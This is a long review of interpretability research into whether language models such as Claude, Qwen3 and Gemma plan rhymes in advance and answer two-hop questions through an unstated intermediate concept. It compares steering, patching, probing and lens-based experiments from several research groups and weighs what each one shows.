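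Hanna and Ameisen looked for backward planning in Qwen3's couplets and found little. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics, and the 14B model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme. When they suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet, the model ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They count this as forward planning.

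Next, they removed the last word from the model's ordinary second line and from the one it had written under steering, then had the model complete both while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the steered line to lead to that rhyme, it should have produced the rhyme more often when completing that line. It produced the rhyme about equally often with either line.

Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3, so the two results seem to conflict. I think the tests differ mainly in sensitivity. In the swap test, the steering is still on when the model chooses the last word, and it may be strong enough to produce the rhyme whatever words come before. In the regeneration test, the first line is removed, so even a slight bias in the remaining words will show up. Qwen3 may therefore prepare slightly for its rhymes but be able to produce them without that preparation.

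The regeneration result could also come from the subject of the lines rather than from planning. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, and a second line on the same subject may well lead to "light" even without a request for a rhyme. The chance level doesn't correct for this. Steering might also transfer a subject, because an average over lines ending in "night", "light" and "bright" contains whatever those lines share besides their sound. A useful control would be to ask for an unrhymed second line after the same first lines and measure how often regeneration still produces a word from the rhyme family.

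### A changed plan or a changed cue

Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme in all 23 models by intervening at the last word of the first line. The main dispute in this literature is whether this changes a plan or only the word that the model has to rhyme with.

Steering can change a model's rhyme even if the model hasn't planned one. Suppose a model improvises every rhyme, so that it picks a word that sounds like "brick" only when it reaches the end of the second line. If someone has altered the activations at "brick" to resemble those for "pain", the model will write "rain", because the change has much the same effect as editing the prompt.

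Maar and colleagues take successful steering as evidence that the model represents its planned rhyme at that point. The model does meet their definition, which requires only an early representation of the rhyme sound. But any model that can rhyme has to represent the sound of the cue, so nearly every rhyming model plans forward by this definition. Hanna and Ameisen's 40% result has a similar weakness, because they also changed features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line.

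Experiments by Ma and Rui make the cue reading more plausible. They gave models the first line of a couplet, ending in "silent doom", and replaced the activations at one position with those from the same line ending in "silent dread". They then counted how often the second line rhymed with "dread", as in one run's "heard a creaking bed". Patching the last word worked well in most models of about 3B and above. Four of the five successful examples they print come from layers 0 to 2, where the activations probably contain little besides the word itself, so patching them is hard to distinguish from replacing the word. Ma and Rui describe these models as conditioning on the rhyme word rather than planning at it.

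Hanna and Ameisen's attribution graphs show how such a model can work. Qwen3 14B starts its second line with little sign of planning. Partway through, features for the approaching end of the line become active and cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line, which brings the rhyme sound forward. Maar and colleagues traced something similar in Gemma 2 9B to two attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each independently select which earlier tokens to read. Throughout the second line, these heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline, but they mostly affect the output near the end.

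They affect more than the rhyme word. In one of the four couplets that Maar and colleagues analysed, the model had to choose between "every trick" and "sun and rain", so it needed the rhyme sound before it wrote "every" or "sun". Giving the two heads their outputs from a steered run reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering's effect on such choices. This is good evidence of backward planning over a few words, but it doesn't show that the plan existed when the line began, because the model could have retrieved the sound of "brick" just before it had to choose.

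Hanna and Ameisen found candidates for the same kind of local planning in the larger Qwen3 models. For example, a feature for saying "night" was sometimes active before the phrase "in the night". When they strengthened such features in children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a phrase that fit the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, and the results depended heavily on how much the researchers strengthened them.

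Researchers can separate a plan from a cue by keeping the cue fixed and changing only the planned word. After a first line ending in "tight", both "night" and "light" rhyme, so a model that switches from one to the other can't be responding to a different cue. When Maar and colleagues tried this by steering at the newline, the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma 3 27B. Steering between rhyme families had a larger effect.

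They had only a handful of first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other, and the steering vector may have carried the subject of those lines as well as the word. With those reservations, the result for Gemma 3 27B is the closest in these open-model studies to Haiku's switch from "rabbit" to "habit". Steering at the last word, by contrast, shows that models use the cue, but not whether they plan.

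### Stored and used information at the newline

Changing the activations at the newline is a cleaner test than changing them at the last word, because a newline has no sound of its own. If changing them at the newline changes the rhyme, earlier layers must have moved some information about the rhyme to that position, and later layers must be able to use it.

Ma and Rui first tested whether the models' activations contain information about the coming rhyme. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line and tested them on another 200. In Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, probes at the newline did much better than probes at the first few words of the second line. The newline's advantage in accuracy over the next position grew with model size, from 0.11 in Gemma 3 1B to 0.38 in Gemma 3 27B. In ordinary text, by contrast, a probe predicting eight tokens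 ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

Ma and Rui then patched the newline to see whether the models used this information. The table gives the share of second lines that took the new rhyme when they replaced the activations at all layers, first at the last word and then at the newline.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
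| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the newline to any large extent. Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time and could redirect the model's rhyme by patching the last word in the early layers. This stopped working at around layer 30, when patching the newline began to work. Newline patches were most effective at layer 33, where they redirected the rhyme at a rate of 0.63. That figure comes from 20 samples for each of five pairs of prompts, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90, so the effect's existence is much better established than its size.

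Most of the effect depends on five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching any single head had no measurable effect. When Ma and Rui patched all five, transferring only the information those heads had drawn from the rhyme word, 57% of lines switched to the new rhyme. That is about 90% of the effect of replacing the newline's whole state at the best layer. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

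These heads read directly from the rhyme word, so the information they carry to the newline may be a copy of the cue rather than a chosen ending, and the scoring doesn't distinguish between the two. The printed prompts also supply the first few words of the second line, such as "when suddenly they", and Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme, so their experiment provides little evidence about backward planning.

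It also leaves open whether Gemma 3 27B uses the newline's activations when they haven't been altered. Maar and colleagues have some evidence that it does. They blocked attention to the last word of the first line, then to the newline, then to both. The model rhymed well with either one blocked and badly with both blocked. With the last word blocked, the model must have been able to get the rhyme from the newline's unaltered activations, provided the newline could still attend to the last word, which the result seems to require. The model's regeneration scores were best only when both positions were available. So the model can get rhyme information from the newline but doesn't depend on it.

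Jacopin looked for such a route in four models with 0.6B to 2.6B parameters and found none. In one experiment, Jacopin injected a feature for "around" at the newline before the last line of a short poem. Gemma 2 2B then began the line with "around" in 703 of 720 samples, but the end of the line did not shift to the new rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about" in the line before.

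This failure might reflect how the features were chosen more than how the models work. Jacopin found the features by checking which words each one promotes directly, which favours features for saying a word immediately over features for planning it. Jacopin therefore repeated the test without features, using pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, and copied the entire state of the newline from one poem into the other at every layer. The fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, against 4 of 1,260 without the copying, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%.

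The newline states in each pair differed, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925. The newline state therefore stored something about the word before it, but the model did not detectably use this information for the rhyme. This agrees with what Ma and Rui found in much larger models. But the patching test covers only Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on these poems to be worth testing.

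The result also affects how to interpret the steering experiments on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B in Jacopin's earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), which described them as replicating the Haiku finding. In the later paper, Jacopin points out that the steering worked only at the token just before the rhyme, which is equally consistent with planning and improvisation.

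### Editing "rabbit" to "mouse" in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's researchers later studied the carrot couplet in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, using a different tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model. The first describes an activation in plain language, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, so the first copy learns to write descriptions that help the second rebuild them accurately. The trained pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

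This procedure does not reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. They stay readable mainly because the researchers first train both copies on summaries of text written by another Claude model. At the newline after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentions a rabbit as the likely end of the verse. It also contains inventions, including a request for help with a poem and a remark about painting in a white jacket, neither of which is in the prompt. On other texts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were more reliable about general themes than specific details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

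Another reason for caution is that the copy writing the description is itself a language model. Given an activation that encodes a carrot and the sound of "grab it", the copy might infer "rabbit" itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen in principle. The word "rabbit" in a description is therefore about as informative as a successful probe, and an intervention is needed to show whether Opus uses that information.

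For the intervention, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The second copy turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between those activations at the newline. Opus then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". They report that this worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, but some lines were garbled, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

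This shows that activity at the newline can influence the end of the line in a more recent model, but it is weaker evidence of planning than the original Haiku experiments. The edited description mentions a mouse many times, so the steering may simply make the word "mouse" more likely anywhere, a possibility that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise themselves. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed very little in the published example. "Like a starving" suits a mouse as well as a rabbit, whereas Haiku had to drop its comparison when it switched to "habit".

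In a stricter version of the experiment, the researchers replaced the newline's whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where the earlier team had located the plan. The Haiku result has thus held up under a second method, though both tests were done at Anthropic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the replacement may have failed in Opus because the relevant information sits at a different layer or is spread over several tokens, or because the rebuilt activation is too inaccurate.

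### Why the verdicts differ

Three of the groups studied Gemma 2 2B and reached different conclusions. Maar and colleagues found that it plans, Nainani and colleagues that it improvises, and Jacopin that it makes no detectable use of the newline for its rhymes. These findings can all be true. The sound of the rhyme is available at the last word of the first line and may slightly affect the middle of the second, but no feature for a particular word such as "habit" acts early, and the newline plays no part. The groups disagree mostly about how much of this a model must do to count as planning.

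Size explains some of the remaining differences. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning grows with scale in Qwen3, and Jacopin's models are probably far smaller than Haiku. But size can't explain everything. Gemma 3 27B uses the newline, while Llama 3.1 70B, the largest open model in these studies, does not. Maar and colleagues could also steer Gemma 2 9B from the newline, although Ma and Rui got no effect there in the larger Gemma 3 12B. The models' training or design must also matter, but nobody has identified which features are responsible.

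Training may affect how much a model plans. In its initial training, a model is always given the correct preceding words, even when it would have written something else. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this reduces the pressure to plan, because a model that fails to prepare for a word is still given the text that leads up to it. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output removes this help, so more of this training may lead a model to plan more. Maar and colleagues report higher planning scores for instruction-tuned models, which is consistent with this idea, though those models also rhyme better in general.

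The tools limit comparisons too. When Jacopin reran the steering method of Maar and colleagues on three of their models, the length of the steering vector ranged from 4 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116 in Gemma 2 2B. Multiplying each vector by the same 1.5 still leaves them with very different lengths, so it is risky to rank the models by how well steering works on them. Feature-based tests work only where the transcoder has suitable features. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* found clear groups of features for rhyme sounds but none for types of code or for cooking, so it couldn't use the same test to look for planning in those areas.

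Patching needs neither transcoders nor a choice of steering strength, and a fuller version would be practical to run on Gemma 3 27B. One could swap the newline state between two prompts that share a rhyme sound but lead to different words, let the model write the whole second line, and check whether the words in between suit the new ending. If they did, an open model would have passed much the same test as Haiku. Jacopin leaves open the harder question of how small a model can be and still show the whole Haiku result, including features for the planned word at the newline.

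## Answering a question through an unstated intermediate concept

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku writes "Austin". Most people would first think of Texas, and it is natural to say that the model did too. Texas appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the only evidence for this step is in the model's activations. A planned rhyme, by contrast, appears at the end of the line.

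Researchers call this a two-hop question because it chains two facts. If r1 maps a city to its state and r2 maps a state to its capital, the answer is r2(r1(Dallas)). The middle value, Texas, is the bridge concept. Saying that the model reasoned through Texas means that it formed a representation of Texas during the forward pass and that this representation helped cause the answer.

A model may also answer such a question correctly without using the intermediate concept. Its training text may have contained a sentence so similar that the model can continue it from memory. Or the model may use a statistical shortcut, which needs only part of the question. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, distinguish two kinds of shortcut. "Dallas" and "Austin" may appear together so often that "Dallas" alone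 makes "Austin" likely. Or the wording may favour a common answer, as when "hosted in the country of" leads to "United States" whatever came before.

An intervention can distinguish two-step reasoning from memory or a shortcut, because only two-step reasoning requires a representation of Texas. If someone replaces that representation with one of California, the model should answer "Sacramento" if it works through the state. Otherwise, it should still answer "Austin".

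### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues computed an attribution graph for the Dallas prompt and grouped its features by hand. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capital cities. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both feed into features for saying "Austin".

The researchers then suppressed one group of features at a time in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. So one part of the computation determines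 which place the question is about, and another determines what kind of answer it needs. A single memorised link from the whole sentence to "Austin" would not produce these separate effects.

To swap Texas for California, the researchers took California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They also tried replacements that are not US states. Some of these had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a computation about states.

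Lindsey and colleagues report that this two-step path coexists with shortcut reasoning on the same prompt. Suppressing the Dallas features can't separate the two, because a direct route from Dallas to Austin would start from the same features. Swapping the Texas features for California ones is more informative because it leaves the Dallas features alone. Any direct influence from Dallas towards "Austin" was therefore presumably still present when the model wrote "Sacramento". This suggests the two-step path can override the shortcut, at least when researchers strengthen it. The experiment doesn't show how much each path contributes in an ordinary run, since the researchers chose how strongly to suppress Texas and add California.

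### Swapping the bridge in other questions

One question about Texas can't show how common this is. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, made similar swaps in newer Claude models on a larger set of questions. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the activations for each token in the vocabulary. Adding to an activation along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write the token now or later. To find the directions, they measure how a small change to the activation h at layer ℓ and position t alters the final layer at that position and every later one, and average over 1,000 prompts:

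J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), with t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J(ℓ) by the model's unembedding matrix gives one direction per token. The averaging removes what is specific to one prompt, so each direction reflects a concept the model could put into words in many contexts.

One of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" direction and how much along "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. This changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

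They repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true bridge. The model's top answer changed to match the new bridge in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues found that in Sonnet 4.5, swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers directly, by about 17% in the median case. The model was therefore using the intermediate concept before it had computed the answer. If swapping the animals had worked only because the "ant" direction already contained a little of "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

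They also built a representation of each bridge without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that hint at the same concept in different ways. They split it into a part made of lens directions, which accounted for only 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping the lens part redirected the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they held the lens directions for the bridge at their original values. Most of the model's representation of China, for example, seems to have little effect on how it answers this kind of question, and the part that has more effect is closely tied to the model's ability to write "China".

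A bridge concept should also be usable for more than one question. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same France-to-China swap to prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's each time. Across sixteen question types covering countries, months, animals and number words, swaps like this worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept had been only weakly visible in the lens, so they may reflect the lens's limits as much as the model's.

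In a broader test, they removed the ten most active lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this over a wide enough band of layers, two-hop accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests and sentiment classification hardly changed. But scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, also fell a long way, so the damage wasn't limited to multi-step questions.

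The same method adds to the evidence on rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", it wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". Both words rhyme with "night", so the swap changed the planned word but not the rhyme sound, and the model changed an earlier word to fit. This is a single example, and because the researchers applied the swap at every position, it doesn't show where in the line the model holds the plan.

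Researchers outside Anthropic have found similar evidence. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma 2 27B on lists such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the model must infer both the task and the country to write "Ottawa". One pair of attention heads carried most of the information about the country. The researchers copied the output of these heads from a prompt that matched universities with telephone codes into one that matched cities with capitals. In over 40% of cases, the model's first choice became the capital of the country from the university prompt. Neither prompt contained that capital, so the heads must have transferred the country rather than a finished answer. The 2B version of Gemma 2 had only a weak and noisy form of this circuit. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the Jacobian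 lens to open models that also take images, and also redirected multi-step answers by changing an intermediate concept.

### How often models manage two steps

Researchers looked for this path before attribution graphs existed. In February 2024, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues published *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, which tested the two steps separately in Meta's LLaMA-2 models, using 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first step, they checked whether naming "Superstition" instead of another song made Stevie Wonder easier to read from the activations. This happened in about 70% of cases. For the second, they strengthened the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder and checked whether its answer moved closer to its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in about 60% of cases.

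Chance would give 50% on each test. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. The evidence was therefore strong for the first step and moderate for the second. The results varied widely by question type, and for up to 23% of types both effects occurred more than 80% of the time. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

These tests measured the direction of small internal changes, not whether the models answered correctly. In November 2024, Yang, Kassner and colleagues measured accuracy after removing as many shortcuts as possible. They kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents, and dropped any question that a model could answer with the subject removed. They then counted how often a model that could answer both parts of a question also answered the full question without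 writing any steps.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4% overall. It scored 82.6% when the bridge was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, but 6.7% when the bridge was a year, as in a question about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born. The overall score is low mainly because about 96% of the 7,232 questions have years as bridges. Only 166 have countries, so the high score comes from a fairly small set. Quoting either figure as the rate at which models reason in two steps would be misleading.

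The models did have the facts they needed. GPT-4o scored 7.6% when it had to answer at once and 92.8% when it could write out the intermediate step (chain of thought). Yang, Kassner and colleagues suggest that models do better with countries because facts about them, alone and in combination, appear so often in training data. The best-known example of two-step reasoning, a question about Dallas and Austin, would almost certainly have failed their filter, since many documents mention both cities and a shortcut is therefore especially likely to exist.

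In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented facts to ensure that a model had never seen two of them together, which no filter can guarantee. They trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", always in separate documents. They also included worked two-hop examples about other characters. The models learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately, they did no better than chance.

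The result changed when Balesni and colleagues made only the first fact fictional. They taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model had already learned the second fact in its original training. Across 17 sets of facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. No training document could have linked the invented person to the answer, so this is a clean demonstration of two-step reasoning without writing out the intermediate step. The rate is low partly because the model could correctly answer only about 65% of the questions that asked for the real facts alone.

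Models also did better than chance when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is weaker evidence of reasoning, because a model trained on text where "Russ" appears shortly before "Showing" can learn to connect them directly.

Newer models do much better on real facts. In January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions without visible reasoning. A typical two-hop question asked which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which a certain person died. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% and 3.9%, and every model was at or near chance with four hops. Gemini's scores were achieved with filler, a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. The count contains no information about the answer, but it gives the model more token positions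 at which to compute. Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning raised its scores.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) tested models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with written reasoning switched off. The models correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions from memory, and at most 12% of those with four or more hops, although they could answer every component question. When the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and mixed with decoys, all three scored 100% at two hops. *Omanic* (2026) reports a similar gap, since direct answers to multi-hop questions were about 60% accurate even when the model got every part right. *ImplicitHop* excluded questions whose subject and answer are directly linked in Wikidata, but it didn't search training text for the two together, so some of the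 37–64% may come from shortcuts.

Smaller models can fail to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and, for each of three other people, named which of the first three was born in the same year. When asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, no model reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy expected from guessing.

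### Why having both facts is not enough

The order of a model's layers could explain some of these failures, but probably not all of them. A model applies its layers in a fixed order, so it can't use Texas to find the capital if the layers that supply Texas come after those that could turn a state into its capital. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, this would happen only about half the time, whereas their models failed completely on pairs of invented facts. They also tried to force the right order by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, but the model still couldn't combine them.

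They suggest instead that the bridge has to serve as both an output and an input. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to produce "Hay", and training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to take "Hay" as an input. A two-hop question requires the internal result of the first lookup to serve as the input to the second, but the two representations may not match. Writing the step out solves this because the model can then read "Hay" as an ordinary word.

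Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found roughly this kind of mismatch in a small eight-layer transformer. They trained it from scratch on every individual fact in an artificial world, but used only some of those facts in two-hop training questions. On new two-hop questions, the model succeeded if the second fact had been the second step in a training question, even if the first fact had only appeared alone. It failed if the second fact had only appeared alone.

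The model represented the intermediate concept by the fifth layer, and Zhang and colleagues could replace this representation with one of the same concept taken from a different fact without making the answer worse. The problem was in the layers above. When the model answers a single-fact question, it has found the answer by layer five, and the upper layers only convert it into output, a step that Zhang and colleagues could reproduce almost perfectly with a linear function. Training on a single fact therefore never requires the upper layers to look up that fact from an intermediate concept.

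They tested this diagnosis by training the upper layers on the missing facts as internal representations, and accuracy rose substantially on the questions the model had failed. As a second remedy, they ran the same four layers twice so that the second pass could use what the first had learned. With this change, the model succeeded on all types of two-hop question.

This account fits the results of Balesni and colleagues well. A real fact about who created Scala could have served as a second step somewhere in the original training data, while an invented fact about Hay's birthplace could not. If the account is right, models should also fail when a real first fact is followed by an invented second fact. Their experiments don't test this case, since all their mixed questions had the invented fact first.

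In Zhang and colleagues' model, then, a probe would have found the bridge on many questions that the model still got wrong.

### When the answer appears before the bridge

If a model reasons from Texas to Austin, we might expect Texas to become readable in an earlier layer than Austin. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this on questions with up to four hops that GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. They copied activations from the question into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what they represent, and recorded the earliest layer whose activation led the model to name each concept. They took the activations from the end of the question's subject ("Dallas" in the earlier example) and from the question's last token.

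The table gives the average earliest layer for the bridge concepts at the subject and for the answer at the last token. A two-hop question has only one bridge concept, so it is both the first and the last.

| Model | Hops | First bridge | Last bridge | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 2 | 4.35 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J 6B | 3 | 3.60 | 5.24 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J 6B | 4 | 5.37 | 8.18 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
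| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 7.41 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.06 | 4.24 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge becomes readable well before the answer in both models. On three-hop questions, the answer becomes readable before the last bridge, though only slightly before it in GPT-J. On four-hop questions, Llama 3's answer becomes readable more than a layer before even the first bridge. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and report that it becomes more common as the number of hops rises. The averages for GPT-J don't show it at four hops, but they come from only 42 questions. Readings from early layers are noisy because the second prompt can lead the model to name a concept by accident. The four-hop result for Llama 3 remained after Liu and colleagues applied filters to remove such accidents.

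Liu and colleagues explain the inversion as broad recall followed by selection. In the early layers, the model brings up many facts related to the words so far. At the end of the question, these can include likely answers, even if the model hasn't yet identified every concept in between. Attention in the deeper layers then picks out the answer. They compare the early appearance of the answer to an intuition. They also find that when a model can answer every part of a question but not the whole, the later concepts are harder to read in its early layers, and the deeper layers often fail to make the right answer stand out.

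An early answer might have no effect on the output, so they also corrupted activations at different positions and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, corrupting the last few tokens in early layers did more damage than corrupting the subject, and the damage grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, corrupting the last few tokens did much less damage than corrupting the subject. Llama 3, which shows the clearest inversion, therefore seems to depend less on its early guess than GPT-J does.

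It can be right to say that a model reasoned through the bridge even if the first trace of the answer appears before the bridge does. A person may have a hunch that the answer is Austin, then recall that Dallas is in Texas and settle on Austin for that reason. We would still say that they reasoned through Texas, provided that recalling a different state would have led them to a different answer. The same condition can apply to a model. Within a forward pass, a representation can influence only later layers, so the bridge must be in place before the model settles on its answer, but the answer may already have been one of several candidates.

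The swaps by Gurnee and colleagues test this condition directly, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 met it on 70% of the two-hop questions. For longer chains of facts, a similar test would replace each intermediate concept in turn and check whether the answer changes to match. The order in which concepts appear can't substitute for this test, because a concept that appears late might still decide between candidate answers, and one that appears early might have no influence if the model reaches the answer by a shortcut.

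A swap also cannot show whether a model needs the bridge when the model has both a two-step path and a shortcut. Replacing the bridge may change the answer even if removing it would not, because the shortcut could still supply the answer after a removal. In that case the model does reason through the bridge, but it would have given the same answer without it.

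## Whether the mental description came before the mechanism

When Anthropic's researchers found "rabbit" features active before the second line began, "planning" was an obvious word for what they saw. Anyone who already knows a mechanism can pick a description to fit it, so the match counts for more if someone proposed that the model plans its rhymes before the mechanism was known, when the claim could still have turned out to be wrong.

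A mental description can enter a study in three ways. Someone may make a dated prediction of what researchers will find inside the model. Someone may use the description as a hypothesis, working out what the activations should look like if the model plans and then checking, without predicting the result. Or someone may apply the description after the mechanism has been found. A dated prediction runs the greatest risk of being wrong. A hypothesis used to guide the search can also fail, provided the researchers know beforehand what would count against it.

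### What Anthropic's researchers expected

In the rhyme case, the researchers expected Claude to improvise but found that it planned ahead. Anthropic reports that they "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead", and Perrigo gives the same account in *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, an article for Time magazine. Their expectation came from the way developers train these models to predict one word at a time, which might well suggest improvisation.

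The researchers had considered the description "the model plans its rhymes" before they found the mechanism, but they favoured a rival hypothesis. They knew roughly what each would look like in a graph.

The evidence for this order of events is the researchers' own recollection. Lindsey and colleagues write that they did not formally preregister their hypotheses (record them before the experiments) or make a blinded comparison. Perrigo's article appeared with the results and presumably relies on the same people. The expectation was also fairly narrow. In a later online discussion, a team member said they hadn't doubted that models plan in general. They had several hypotheses about poetry, and this kind of planning didn't look like the best one until they saw the evidence.

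Still, the finding of planning is more credible because the team expected improvisation and was looking for signs of it. Researchers label features by hand, and a team hoping to find planning might too easily read an ambiguous feature as a planned word.

### Earlier evidence that models prepare for later words

Other researchers had been looking for signs of forethought since at least 2023. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to read later tokens from a single activation in GPT-J-6B, an open six-billion-parameter model. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New York City". They asked whether the activation at "in" already contained information about "York" as well as "New".

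Their best method was to move the activation into a run on a different prompt, which they had trained to bring out such information, and compare the model's output there with its original output. For the token after next, the two matched more than 48% of the time at the best layers. A baseline that guessed each token from the one before it matched the original output 20% of the time. When the model was at least 90% confident, the method's match rate rose to 95%.

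This doesn't show that the model planned. "New York" is a fixed phrase, and a model could represent the whole name at "in" because it has looked up where the arena is. And although the experiment shows that a later computation can use the information, it doesn't show that the model chose "New" to reach "York".

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) start from the finding that people think ahead while speaking, and ask whether transformers do too. They distinguish two explanations of why an activation might contain information about later tokens. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something at one position that doesn't help there but will help later. Under "breadcrumbs", it computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well.

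Their test depends on how training adjusts a model. Let θ(i) be the weights as used at position i, and ℓ(j) the expected error at position j. Training changes the weights according to

∇ℓ = Σ(i) Σ(j ≥ i) ∂ℓ(j) / ∂θ(i)

The terms with j greater than i train the model to compute things at position i that reduce its error at later positions, which is pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without these terms, so their training did not encourage pre-caching. If a myopic model does much worse than an ordinary one, pre-caching must have been helping the ordinary model.

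Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task in which the right output sometimes depended on the sines of the ten previous inputs. A model could do well by computing each sine when its input arrived, before it was needed. Ordinary two-layer models learned to do this and had errors below 0.1, whereas always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. The myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26. On natural language, however, myopic training made the small model GPT-2 only slightly worse, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The drop in performance was no longer negligible for Pythia 2.8B, and they suggested that larger models were "planning for the future" in a way that small ones cannot.

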